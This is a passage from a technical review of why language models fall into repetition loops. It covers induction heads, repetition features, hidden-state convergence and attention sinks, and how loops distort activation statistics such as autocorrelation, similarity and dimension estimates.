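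Repetition neurons may amplify the copying signal from induction heads. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as often doing this downstream of the heads. Hiraoka and Inui found that the two were concentrated in different layers, especially in Pythia and Llama. This is at most weak evidence against the survey's account, since a component that amplifies a signal should sit in a later layer than its source. In Gemma-2B, induction heads were most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in layer 18.

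A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its role hard to interpret. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, used sparse autoencoders to look for more specific components. A sparse autoencoder learns to approximate each hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

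$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is its activation, which is zero for most features on any given token. Researchers can turn a feature up by adding a multiple of its direction to the hidden state.

Yao and colleagues turned up one feature at a time in two layers of each of three models, and scored the resulting text from 0 to 1 by how much of it was words used more than once. They called a feature a repetition feature if its text scored at least 0.4. The table shows the average scores on questions that ask for lists, with the features left alone, with randomly chosen other features on, and with all of the layer's repetition features on or off.

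| Model and layer | Unchanged | Other features on | Repetition features on | Repetition features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| GPT2-small, layer 11 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

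The researchers selected these features because turning them up increased repetition, so the large increases mainly confirm that the selection worked. The decreases are better evidence, since they played no part in the selection. But they were mostly small on easy factual questions, where the models repeated little to begin with.

It's also unclear whether these features represent repetition. The ones that appeared in more than one set of questions were associated with names, times and mathematics. Steering a model toward names will make it write a lot of names, and the score counts repeated words whether or not they form a loop. Even when the researchers amplified a feature they had classed as ordinary, which was associated with political campaigns, the model kept mentioning presidents.

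### The same loop from two prompts

A component can promote repetition without being responsible for every loop. Mahaut and Franzon tested whether loops have a single mechanism by making Pythia write the same loop in two situations. They gave it the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences from its training collection and had it continue with greedy decoding. It looped in 82% of cases. For each loop they kept two prompts:

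- The natural prompt was the original text up to the point where the loop began.
- The copying prompt was the looping sequence written out twice, with none of the text that had led to it.

For example, one copying prompt repeated a sentence about ruthenium complexes being more efficient catalysts. Every copying prompt produced the expected loop, so the outputs matched and only the way the model came to produce them differed.

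The model was confident from the start after natural prompts, whereas after copying prompts its confidence rose steeply around the second pass. The two conditions converged over the first ten passes. The design probably exaggerates the initial gap. Mahaut and Franzon started the copying condition with a single copy of the sequence, and without the preceding text the model had little basis for predicting it. They had also chosen the natural prompts because the model went on to loop after them.

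The attention heads give stronger evidence that loops after natural prompts and loops after copying prompts have different mechanisms. Mahaut and Franzon estimated how much the output of each head in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia favored the token that would continue the loop over the most likely token that would break it. One head in layer 8 strongly favored the loop after natural prompts but opposed it after copying prompts. A head in layer 10 favored the loop after copying prompts and had almost no effect after natural ones. After natural prompts, most heads favored the loop at least slightly, and none opposed it much. After copying prompts, most heads were close to neutral, and a few opposed the loop more strongly with each pass, even as the model as a whole became more confident.

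Two other heads, in layers 4 and 9, were active in both conditions. After natural prompts, they became fully active only at the second pass, when the context first contained two copies of the sequence. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop starts by other means and then triggers the copying mechanism once there is something to copy. If so, the cause of a loop could change while the repeated text stays the same. The experiment did not involve switching these heads off, so it shows what each head's output favored but not whether the loop depended on that head.

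The third comparison used top-p sampling, which picks the next token at random from the smallest set of most probable candidates whose total probability reaches about $p$. With few copies in the prompt and $p$ below 0.5, nearly all outputs still contained repetition, but the repeated text often changed. With more copies, the copying condition produced almost exactly the greedy loop even at high values of $p$, while the natural condition produced more varied text.

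In one case the greedy loop was an advertisement for a free download of *Mortal Kombat: Legacy*. The copying prompt produced this loop at all three values of $p$. The natural prompt, an advertisement for a *Justice League* film, led to a loop about that film at $p = 0.2$ and to ordinary prose about superhero films at 0.6. This is a little surprising, since sampling should change the text less when the model is confident. Perhaps the model is confident on average but unsure at a few points, such as which film to name.

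These results mean that looping text isn't enough to identify a single internal cause, even when the repetition is exact. A researcher who reads "I am a disgrace" 86 times can't tell whether the model was likely to write it anyway or was copying its last two lines. The last repetitions are the least informative because the model is confident by then in either case, so the beginning of the loop is a better place to look for the cause.

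The 2026 survey makes a similar division. It describes a specialized circuit for copying, but says that loops arising without repetitive prompts use no dedicated circuit and depend on attention collapsing onto uninformative tokens such as newlines. The survey associates high confidence with the copying circuit, whereas in Mahaut and Franzon's experiment the model was at first more confident in the natural loops. Researchers therefore can't reliably use confidence to tell the two kinds of loop apart unless they also know how far the loop has run.

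### Do these findings apply to large models?

Self-reinforcement is likely to extend to large models. Mahaut and Franzon found it in Pythia models with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and probabilities rose more sharply in the larger ones. The 6.9-billion-parameter model looped on 83% of natural prompts, about as often as the 1.4-billion one. The researchers ran the largest model at reduced numerical precision and on fewer sentences, so small differences between sizes mean little.

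The division between mechanisms is less certain. In the smallest Pythia, the same two heads dominated in both conditions, and the contrast became clear only at 1.4 billion parameters. The largest model showed hints of it. This could mean larger models have more ways to sustain a loop, but three models from one family can't establish a trend.

Pythia may also be an unusual model family. In Vera Zúñiga's two-token test, it was the only one of four families trained on the Pile that regularly got stuck repeating a single token. The others included RWKV and Mamba, which are not transformers. The test is weak evidence about loops in prompted text, but it is a good reason to repeat Mahaut and Franzon's experiment on another family.

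Claims about particular components are the hardest to extend to larger models. The largest model Yao and colleagues studied had 8 billion parameters, and turning on repetition features had the strongest effect in the smallest, GPT2-small. If a large model spreads copying over nearly all its attention heads, the few most active components may explain only a small part of the loop.

These experiments also used exact repetition or counted repeated words, and none of them examined a reasoning model. Literal copying can't sustain a semantic loop, because the wording changes from pass to pass. Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads in large models also match more loosely: after A has been followed by B, a token similar to A leads the model to predict something similar to B. They found heads that both copied literally and handled more abstract patterns, so the same heads could in principle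 help a model restate an argument in new words. Testing that would require measuring those heads' activity during a semantic loop, before it becomes verbatim.

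## What happens to a model's internal states during a loop?

When a reasoning model enters a loop, its entropy falls almost to zero and its hidden states start to repeat along with its text. Duan and colleagues documented both changes and concluded that a loop is an internal state fundamentally different from normal reasoning. But repeated text alone would produce much of what they measured.

### LoopBench

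Duan and colleagues built LoopBench to provoke loops. GPT-5 wrote its 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three of the tasks are long calculations (square roots, long division, and Newton's method of successive approximation). The other four require tracking many steps: the Tower of Hanoi, path planning, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, and puzzles about what each of several logicians can deduce.

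They counted two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, a digit or group of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens. In a statement loop, the model repeats one or more whole sentences. The table gives loop rates for a selection of models. The open models ran at temperature 0.6 with a mild penalty on tokens they had already used, and the last three in the table ran through their companies' online services at default settings.

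| Model | Numerical | Statement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 24.3% | 5.8% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 27.8% | 13.4% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-base (no reasoning training) | 20.6% | 1.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
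| MiMo-V2-Flash, thinking | 18.6% | 4.9% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models. No open model without reasoning training had a statement-loop rate above 3%, but these models had numerical loops about as often as reasoning models did. Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between looping and model size. In the Qwen3 family, though, the larger model had fewer statement loops and more numerical ones, a difference that the total doesn't show.

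The numerical loop rates probably count some correct answers as loops. One sample problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The answer is exactly 9,999, so a correct response ends with 700 zeros, and a model that writes each zero as a separate token would be marked as looping. Duan and colleagues justify their threshold by saying that no problem needs more than 500 digits, but this one asks for 700 decimal places. The statement loops are therefore better evidence of a malfunction.

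Raising the temperature reduced looping much more in some models than in others. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 92% of the problems at temperature 0.1 and on 19% at temperature 1. Phi-4-reasoning's rate fell only from 53% to 48%, because its numerical loops became more common as its statement loops became rarer.

### What changes when a loop begins

Duan and colleagues examined the internal states of two models, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. During normal reasoning, entropy fluctuated from token to token. When a loop began, entropy dropped abruptly toward zero and the score of the most probable token jumped.

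In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal responses, words such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively" were most frequent, and drew the most attention, shortly before the exact repetition of a statement loop began. These words are signs of uncertainty, since reasoning models tend to write them where several continuations are plausible. A model can therefore go from unsure to almost certain within a few sentences without having solved anything.

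The model attended mostly to the attention sink at the start of the context and to the most recent 128 tokens. Once a loop fills those 128 tokens, most of the text the model attends to is its own repetition. Earlier copies also drew a growing share of attention, partly because their number grew with each pass through the loop.

As mentioned earlier, a token's hidden states in successive passes become almost identical. Duan and colleagues measured this at each layer with the cosine similarity of the two states $u$ and $v$:

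$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In later passes it was nearly 1 and the distance between the vectors was close to zero, so they almost matched in length as well as direction.

Duan and colleagues call this "state collapse". Their comparison shows that each token's hidden state comes to match that of the same token one pass earlier, not that all the states in the loop become the same, as the name might suggest. A loop with a period of 50 tokens can still have 50 quite different states at every layer, recurring in a fixed order.

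### What do the classifiers detect?

The strongest evidence for a distinct looping state is that Duan and colleagues' classifiers could distinguish looping states from normal ones almost perfectly. They trained three types of classifier for each of the two models, using single tokens for numerical loops and averages over sentences for statement loops. The area under the curve (AUC) was at least 0.996 in every case, which means that a randomly chosen looping state gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one at least 99.6% of the time.

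A transformer computes its hidden states only from the tokens in its context, so a looping state can't exist independently of the text. The classifiers must therefore use some properties of the text, and exact repetition is the obvious candidate because the researchers used it to label the examples. A program that searched for repeated strings could match those labels without using hidden states.

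The classifiers could also do well without detecting repetition. Loops come late in a response, so position alone would help. Statement loops are full of expressions of doubt, such as "I'm stuck" and "This is getting too complicated", which a classifier could learn to recognize. Later passes are also almost identical, so a classifier tested on one pass may have been trained on nearly the same state from another, unless the researchers kept whole responses out of the training data.

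Signs of repetition also appear in shallow layers. In *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found them in vision-language, text-only and reasoning models by comparing what each layer adds to the hidden states at positions one period apart. But in normal output, where no phrase dominates, their method compares neighboring tokens instead. Positions one period apart hold the same token, while neighboring positions usually hold different ones. Shallow-layer states depend heavily on the current token, so they would show a contrast with normal output in any repeated text. Still, damping the components the researchers identified reduced looping by 57% on average, so the shallow layers contribute to loops in some way.

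Mahaut and Franzon provide better evidence that hidden states reflect more than the repeated words. They produced the same loop from two different prompts and found that different attention heads promoted it in each case. This difference must have come from the text before the loop. The result suggests that "looping" covers more than one internal condition, though it doesn't show that Duan and colleagues' classifiers pick up such differences. Lazaridis and colleagues similarly treat "doom looping" as separate from the "fast-commit" loops that they tried to stop by editing neurons.

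### Circling before exact repetition

If the classifiers detected only exact repetition, they should give no warning before it begins, and they do give one. Duan and colleagues applied the linear classifier to the average final-layer state of each sentence, which gave a score $x_i$ for sentence $i$. They then kept a running total:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here $r$ is the average score in normal responses. A single high score raises the total only briefly, but a run of them accumulates, and an alarm sounds when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

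Across eight models, the alarm went off before the exact repetition in 64% to 76% of looping responses, on average 37 to 51 sentences early. It also went off in 24% to 34% of responses that never looped. False alarms this frequent matter when loops are rare. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the alarm went off before 76% of loops and in 28% of normal responses. About 7% of this model's responses on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination had statement loops. If the alarm's rates held there, only about one alarm in six would precede a real loop.

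The sentence clusters from the same work give some idea of what the alarm responds to. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by their average hidden states using k-means, which assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest center. They then drew each looping response as a path from cluster to cluster. The path has to cycle during exact repetition because identical sentences have almost identical averages, but it began to cycle while the sentences still differed. One cluster from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B contained both "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem. Let me check again."

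Duan and colleagues call this semantic circling. The two sentences have a similar role, but both also begin with "Wait," and averaged hidden states reflect wording as well as meaning. The clustering also does not show that circling leads to a loop, because every path they plotted came from a response that ended in one. The false alarms suggest that many responses pass through something similar and recover.

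They also tried interrupting the circling by inserting an instruction to conclude and give the answer when the alarm sounded. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then finished its reasoning in 88% of cases, compared with 80% when they waited until a sentence had repeated three times. With 50 responses, that is a difference of four, which is only slight evidence that circling is easier to escape than exact repetition.

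### Why periodic text gives nearly periodic attention

Hidden states repeat when the text does because of how attention is computed. Each attention head turns the current token's hidden state into a vector called a query and every available token's hidden state into a vector called a key. The more closely the query matches a key, the higher that token's score and the larger its attention weight. Many current models encode word order with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which split queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position.

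Let $q_t^{(j)}$ be the $j$-th pair in the query at position $t$, $k_i^{(j)}$ the same pair in the key at position $i$, and $R(\theta)$ a rotation by the angle $\theta$. Leaving out a constant factor, the score is

$$s_{t,i} = \sum_j \left(R(\omega_j t)\,q_t^{(j)}\right)^{\!\top} R(\omega_j i)\,k_i^{(j)} = \sum_j q_t^{(j)\top} R(\omega_j (i-t))\,k_i^{(j)},$$

where $\omega_j$ sets how fast pair $j$ rotates. The two rotations combine into one that depends only on $i-t$, the distance between the tokens.

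Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, applied this to loops. (They also built a test set called LoopBench, which is unrelated to the one above.) Suppose the text has period $P$, and that queries and keys one period apart are almost equal: $q_t \approx q_{t-P}$ and $k_i \approx k_{i-P}$. Moving both positions back by $P$ leaves the distance between them unchanged, so $s_{t,i} \approx s_{t-P,\,i-P}$. In a loop with a period of five, token 100 scores token 90 almost exactly as token 95 scored token 85. If queries change by at most $\delta_q$ over one period and keys by at most $\delta_k$, then

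$$|s_{t,i} - s_{t-P,i-P}| \le \sum_j \left(\delta_q \|k_{i-P}^{(j)}\| + \delta_k \|q_{t-P}^{(j)}\| + \delta_q\delta_k\right).$$

The derivation is partly circular. It assumes that queries and keys nearly repeat, but these are computed from hidden states, so this is close to assuming that the hidden states nearly repeat. The assumption is safe in the first layer, because a repeated token starts with the same vector each time, so its queries and keys are identical before rotation.

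Even there, periodic scores don't guarantee periodic attention weights, because each pass adds more tokens to share a head's attention. For example, if a 50-token loop follows 1,000 tokens of other text and a head attends equally to every token, the earlier text gets 95% of the attention after one pass, 50% after 20 and 9% after 200. The head's output would therefore keep drifting for a long time. The concentration of attention that Duan and colleagues observed probably explains why real states settle sooner. The sink stays the same throughout the loop, and the most recent 128 tokens look much the same at corresponding points in successive passes.

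### Convergence after many copies

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, proved that the hidden states do eventually settle. They considered a prompt made up of a question $y$, a block $x$ repeated $N$ times, and an ending $z$. Let $E_\ell^{(N)}$ be the hidden state after $\ell$ layers at some fixed token of the ending. The theorem states that at every layer,

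$$\lim_{N\to\infty} E_\ell^{(N)} = E_\ell^{(\infty)},$$

where $E_\ell^{(\infty)}$ is a finite vector. The next-token probabilities therefore converge too.

The proof assumes that the model runs without randomness, uses RoPE as its only source of position information, and has an unlimited context window. It also assumes that hidden states stay within fixed bounds and that the steps between attention layers are continuous, so that a small change in input never causes a disproportionately large change in output.

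The proof works up through the layers one at a time. With RoPE, the attention score between two given tokens is a sum of a fixed number of waves in the distance between them, so it oscillates but stays bounded. In the first layer, a head's output is a ratio of two averages over the context. Averages of such waves converge as the block repeats, so the head's output converges, and so does the rest of the layer. The same argument shows that, within the repeated region, the states of corresponding tokens in late copies differ by less than any chosen $\epsilon$. The second layer's input is therefore almost periodic, which is enough to repeat the argument there and in every layer above. This proves the near-periodicity that *LoopGuard* assumed.

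The assumptions even seem to imply that the limit can't depend on the question unless the block or the ending repeats part of it, because if scores are bounded, the question's share of attention shrinks toward zero as copies accumulate. Yet Hu and colleagues describe the limits as "query-dependent", probably because practical numbers of copies are too small for that share to vanish. For example, if a block has 10 tokens and one token of the question scores 10 points higher than each of them, that token still gets 69% of the head's attention after 1,000 copies.

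Hu and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters at 1,000 copies. They measured how far each layer favored the repeated answer over the model's original one, and counted the layers in which this difference had stopped changing. They didn't compare whole hidden states. With a tolerance of 0.1, between 87% and 100% of layers had converged. With a tolerance of 0.01, the share ranged from 34% to 95%, depending on the model, the questions and the part of the layer.

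They put the repeated block in the prompt, but the result also applies to loops that a model writes itself, because the same tokens in the same order produce the same hidden states whoever wrote them. The theorem describes the states that result if the text keeps repeating. It doesn't predict that the loop will continue, because those states may lead the model to produce a token that ends it.

### When the loop is a single token

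Repeating a single token can have just that effect, because it interferes with the attention sink. When nothing in the context is relevant, the sink absorbs the surplus attention while adding little to the result. Yona and colleagues traced how LLaMA-2 turns the first token into a sink:

1. In the first attention layer, heads prefer tokens other than the current one. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it can attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive output.
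2. In the next layer, one or two "sink neurons" respond to this output and add very large values to the first token's hidden state. Its norm, or length, becomes far greater than that of other tokens.
3. Later layers give this enlarged state much of their attention.

Now suppose that $k$ ordinary tokens come first, followed by $n$ copies of one token. The last copy can attend to many positions, but nearly all of them hold the same token. What a head collects from each position is a third vector, the value, which RoPE doesn't rotate, so every copy contributes the same value $v$ in the first layer. A weighted average of many identical vectors is just $v$, which is also what a token gets by attending only to itself. Yona and colleagues proved that the two results differ by at most

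$$\frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n},$$

where $r$ is the length of the largest value vector and $\delta$ depends on how widely the attention scores can vary. Doubling the number of copies halves this bound. The first layer therefore can't tell a late copy from a first token. The sink neurons respond, the repeated tokens acquire huge norms, and later layers attend to them as if each were the start of the text.

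Switching off the sink neurons greatly reduced these norms, which is good evidence that the neurons cause them. The number of copies needed to create a sink ranged from 450 in LLaMA-1 to 4,000 in Llama 3. Some tokens, such as "dust", didn't create one in LLaMA-2. The first layer worked in this way only in LLaMA-2.

A repeated sentence differs from a single repeated token because its tokens have different value vectors. Averaging over them doesn't reproduce the output of a token that attends only to itself, so a model that repeats "I am a disgrace" probably won't show the huge norms seen with "the the the".

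### Losing count

In a long single-token loop, a model's hidden states may also stop encoding how many copies of the token it has written. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that if two sequences are identical except that one repeats the last token once more, their final hidden states become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. They call this representational collapse.

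Rounding makes the problem worse. Language models often use a number format called bfloat16, in which values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. If an attention head averages one 0 with 50 ones, the result is 0.9804. With 51 ones it is 0.9808, and both round to the same number. Barbero and colleagues found that the difference between Gemma 7B's hidden states for $n$ and $n+1$ ones was close to the limit of numerical precision after about 50 digits. When asked to count long rows of ones, Gemini 1.5 often answered 100 whatever the true number.

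Their proof assumes that information about position fades with distance, which is doubtful for models that use RoPE because its rotations make attention scores oscillate. Hu and colleagues' theorem reaches a similar conclusion without that assumption. If the states after $N$ copies and after $N+1$ copies approach the same limit, the difference between them must shrink to zero, whether the repeated block is one token or a paragraph.

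The speed of the collapse depends on what is repeated. When Barbero and colleagues put a comma after every third digit in a row of ones, Gemma's hidden states stayed well apart at the lengths they tested. This sequence is still periodic, so its states should also converge eventually, but a little variety within each repetition can delay this considerably.

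## Which activation measurements do loops distort?

Researchers rarely interpret hidden states one at a time. They usually reduce a whole run to one number, such as an average, a correlation or a classifier's accuracy. Late in a loop, each token's hidden state nearly matches the one from the previous pass, because both the text and the pattern of attention have begun to repeat. If $f$ is any quantity computed from a hidden state $h_t$, its average over a long loop of period $P$ therefore approaches its average over a single pass:

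$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(h_t) \approx \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} f(h_i).$$

The result depends on which words the model happened to get stuck on, and letting the model run longer doesn't make it more representative.

### Autocorrelation and spectral power

For a series of activation norms $a_1, \ldots, a_T$ with average $\bar a$, the autocorrelation at lag $k$ is

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}(a_t-\bar a)(a_{t-k}-\bar a)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(a_t-\bar a)^2}.$$

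Dadfar computed autocorrelation at lag 1, which compares each token's norm with its neighbor's. Suppose a loop has gone on long enough for the norms to repeat in a fixed block. The table shows three such blocks with the same average (12), minimum and maximum.

| Repeating block of norms | Standard deviation | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Strongest frequency (cycles per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14 | 2.0 | −1 | 1/2 |
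| 10, 12, 14, 12 | 1.4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 14, 14, 14, 14 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1/8 |

In the block 10, 14, neighbors always lie on opposite sides of the average, so each product in the numerator is −4. Dividing by the variance, 4, gives an autocorrelation of −1. In 10, 12, 14, 12, every pair of neighbors includes a 12, the average, so all the products are zero and so is the autocorrelation. With four 10s followed by four 14s, six of the eight neighboring pairs match and contribute 4 each, while the other two contribute −4 each. The average product is 2, and the autocorrelation is 0.5.

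All three series are perfect loops, so the lag-1 autocorrelation depends on the content of the repeated block, and looping doesn't always raise it. Every loop has an autocorrelation close to 1 at a lag equal to its period, but a study that measures only lag 1 will usually miss this. A researcher could read a lag-1 value of 0.5 as a sign of persistent or recursive processing when the model was stuck on a phrase whose neighboring tokens have similar norms. A loop on a different phrase could lower the value instead.

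The move from ordinary text into a loop can also raise the autocorrelation, whatever the loop contains. Suppose the norms alternate between 10 and 14 in the first half of a run and between 20 and 24 in the second. Each half on its own has a lag-1 autocorrelation of −1, but the autocorrelation of the whole run is about 0.72, because nearly every norm is on the same side of the overall average as the next one.

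Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, used a version of autocorrelation that compares the directions of hidden states instead of their norms. They took the cosine similarity between a token's state and the states 5 to 20 tokens earlier, and found that in ordinary text this similarity varied with the token's position. A loop with a period of 7 tokens would produce peaks at lags of 7 and 14. A loop with a period of 50 would produce no peak in that range unless phrases also recurred within each pass.

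Spectral power describes the same series in terms of frequencies. At a frequency of $f$ cycles per token, it is

$$S(f) = \left|\sum_{t=1}^{T}(a_t-\bar a)\,e^{-2\pi i f t}\right|^2.$$

Dadfar added up the power at the lowest frequencies to measure slow oscillations in activation size. When a loop repeats many times, nearly all of its power is at $1/P$ cycles per token and multiples of that frequency, where $P$ is the number of tokens in the repeated text. A two-token loop therefore has almost no low-frequency power, whereas a loop that repeats a 200-token paragraph can have a strong component at 0.005 cycles per token. The paragraph's length determines that frequency, but a researcher might mistake the component for a slow rhythm in the model's processing.

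Raw power grows with the length of the run, so Dadfar also divided it by the number of tokens. This removes the effect of length for irregular fluctuations, whose power at a given frequency grows in proportion to length. But a loop's power at its own frequency grows with the square of its length, so a loop that lasts twice as long still has twice the normalized power.

Spectral power and autocorrelation also don't provide independent evidence, so if both change when a model starts looping, that counts as one finding. In a long loop, the lag-1 autocorrelation is the average of $\cos(2\pi f)$ over all frequencies, weighted by their power. The eight-token block has 85% of its power at frequency 1/8 and 15% at 3/8, which gives an autocorrelation of $0.85 \times 0.71 - 0.15 \times 0.71 \approx 0.5$, as before.

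### Norms and sample size

The standard deviation of the norms is supposed to measure how much the model's internal state fluctuates, and Dadfar interprets a low value as steady-state processing. In a long loop, however, it equals the standard deviation within the repeated block. By this measure, a model whose norms repeat 10, 12, 14, 12 is steadier than one whose norms repeat 10, 14, although both are stuck in loops.

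Loops tend to lower the maximum norm, because the model stops producing new values after a pass or two. If norms were independent and followed a bell curve, the largest of 1,000 would lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the largest of 10 only about 1.5. A model could therefore appear calmer in a looping run than in an ordinary run of the same length.

A loop of one token can have the opposite effect, because it can produce the huge norms that Yona and colleagues found in LLaMA-2. The maximum and standard deviation would then rise sharply, and a researcher might mistake several hundred repetitions of "the" for a surge of activity.

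Loops distort the error margins around these numbers most. The usual standard error of an average is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation and $n$ is the number of independent observations. Suppose that 1,000 tokens repeat a 10-token block and the states have converged. The data then contain only 10 distinct observations, so a standard error that assumes 1,000 is $\sqrt{1000/10} = 10$ times too small. A difference of half the correct standard error, which is too small to be evidence of a real difference, would look like a difference of five standard errors. Even 10 may overstate the number of independent observations, since the 10 tokens come from one phrase in one run.

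A common correction for dependent data can fail here. It estimates the effective sample size from the lag-1 autocorrelation:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-r_1}{1+r_1}.$$

The formula assumes that the dependence fades steadily with distance, but in a loop it returns in full after every period. For 1,000 tokens that repeat a four-token block with values 10, 12, 14, 12, the formula gives 1,000, which is no correction. For the eight-token block it gives 333, and for the two-token block with values 10, 14 it requires division by zero.

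### Similarity between states

Researchers often summarize a set of hidden states by the average cosine similarity of all pairs. In a long loop, about one pair in $P$ consists of two copies of the same state, with a similarity near 1. If the different tokens in the block have an average similarity of $\bar c$, the average over the loop is about

$$\frac{1}{P} + \left(1-\frac{1}{P}\right)\bar c.$$

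With $\bar c = 0.5$, this comes to 0.55 for a period of 10, 0.6 for a period of five and 0.75 for a period of two. The model's representations appear more alike, even though the states of different tokens are no closer together than before.

Copied text could affect even a comparison restricted to one word. Dadfar had Llama 3.1 8B write ten texts about its own processing and ten about a sunrise over a lake, and compared the model's final-layer states wherever it wrote "glint". The average similarity was 0.96 within the first group, 0.97 within the second and 0.53 between them. If the model kept using the word in one stock sentence for each topic, that repetition would raise the similarity within each group, and the gap between groups would partly reflect the difference between the two sentences. Repetition probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the direction that separated the two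 groups also separated 40 new prompts that didn't contain the word.

A related measure is how much of a hidden state a researcher can reconstruct from earlier ones. Lubana and colleagues projected each state onto the space spanned by the preceding $w$ states. They then calculated the share of variance that the projections $c$ preserved, adding up the variances over all dimensions $d$:

$$\text{explained variance} = \frac{\sum_d \operatorname{var}(c_{t,w,d})}{\sum_d \operatorname{var}(x_{t,d})}.$$

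In ordinary text, 500 tokens of context explained up to 80% of the variance in hidden states, so treating these states as independent is a mistake even without a loop. In a converged loop, the explained variance approaches 100% once the window covers one full pass, because the earlier states then include a near-copy of the current one. Researchers could easily misread this as a model integrating its context unusually well.

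### Dimension

Dimension is an estimate of how many directions, or degrees of freedom, a set of states uses. Lubana and colleagues scaled $M$ states $x_1, \ldots, x_M$ to length 1 and calculated an effective rank:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M^2-M}{\sum_{i,j}(x_i^\top x_j)^2 - M}.$$

This measure is about $k$ for a large sample spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions. It rose steadily with position in ordinary text, which they took to mean that later states carry more information.

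If a researcher instead pooled the tokens of a single looping run, the loop's period would limit the result. With 100 passes through a block of 10 perpendicular states, the formula gives 10.1, regardless of how many dimensions the model has. The researcher might conclude that the model was using fewer concepts. Lubana and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing states at the same position in different texts, so a loop in one text contributed only one state to each comparison.

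Other estimators use distances between neighboring states. *TwoNN*, which *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applied to GPT-2 and other models, takes the ratio $\mu_i$ of the distance from state $i$ to its second-nearest neighbor and the distance to its nearest one:

$$\hat k = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \mu_i}.$$

In a high-dimensional space the two distances tend to be similar, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is high. As *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) notes, such methods assume a locally uniform sample from a single manifold, roughly a smooth surface. Copies break this assumption, and they can distort the estimate in either direction:

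- If a state has one near-copy and its next neighbor is a thousand times farther away, $\log\mu_i$ is 6.9. A dataset full of such states would have an estimated dimension of about 0.14.
- If both of the nearest neighbors are copies, the ratio depends on tiny leftover differences between passes. When one is just 10% farther away than the other, the estimate is about 10.
- If the copies match exactly, the nearest distance is zero and the formula breaks down.

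*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar estimator with 20 neighbors on states from generated answers to 50 school math problems, and treated low values as a sign of a compact representation. It stopped each answer after 30 tokens, which left little room for loops. In an answer of several thousand tokens that ended in a loop, all 20 neighbors of a state could be copies of it.

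### Correlation dimension and perplexity

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, tested a dimension estimate on repetitive text directly. They used the model's next-token predictions instead of its hidden states. At each position, they recorded the logarithm of the probability of every token in the vocabulary. They then counted the share of position pairs, $S(\varepsilon)$, whose vectors were less than $\varepsilon$ apart. The correlation dimension $d$ describes how quickly this share shrinks as $\varepsilon$ does:

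$$S(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{d} \quad \text{as } \varepsilon \to 0.$$

If the vectors lay along a line, halving $\varepsilon$ would halve the number of pairs closer than $\varepsilon$, so $d$ would be 1. If they lay on a flat surface, it would quarter the number, so $d$ would be 2. In an exact loop of period $P$, about one pair in $P$ has a distance of zero, so the number stops shrinking as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller and $d$ is 0.

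Articles from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* had an average correlation dimension of 6.27, compared with 1.83 for explicitly repetitive texts. The repetitive texts' dimension probably stayed above zero because the model's predictions still varied a little from pass to pass and the estimate relied on a range of distances. When Du and Tanaka-Ishii converted ten Japanese novels to a purely phonetic script, a standard measure of repeated word pairs changed by 30% on average but the correlation dimension changed by only 6%, so the dimension reflects more than the number of repeated words.

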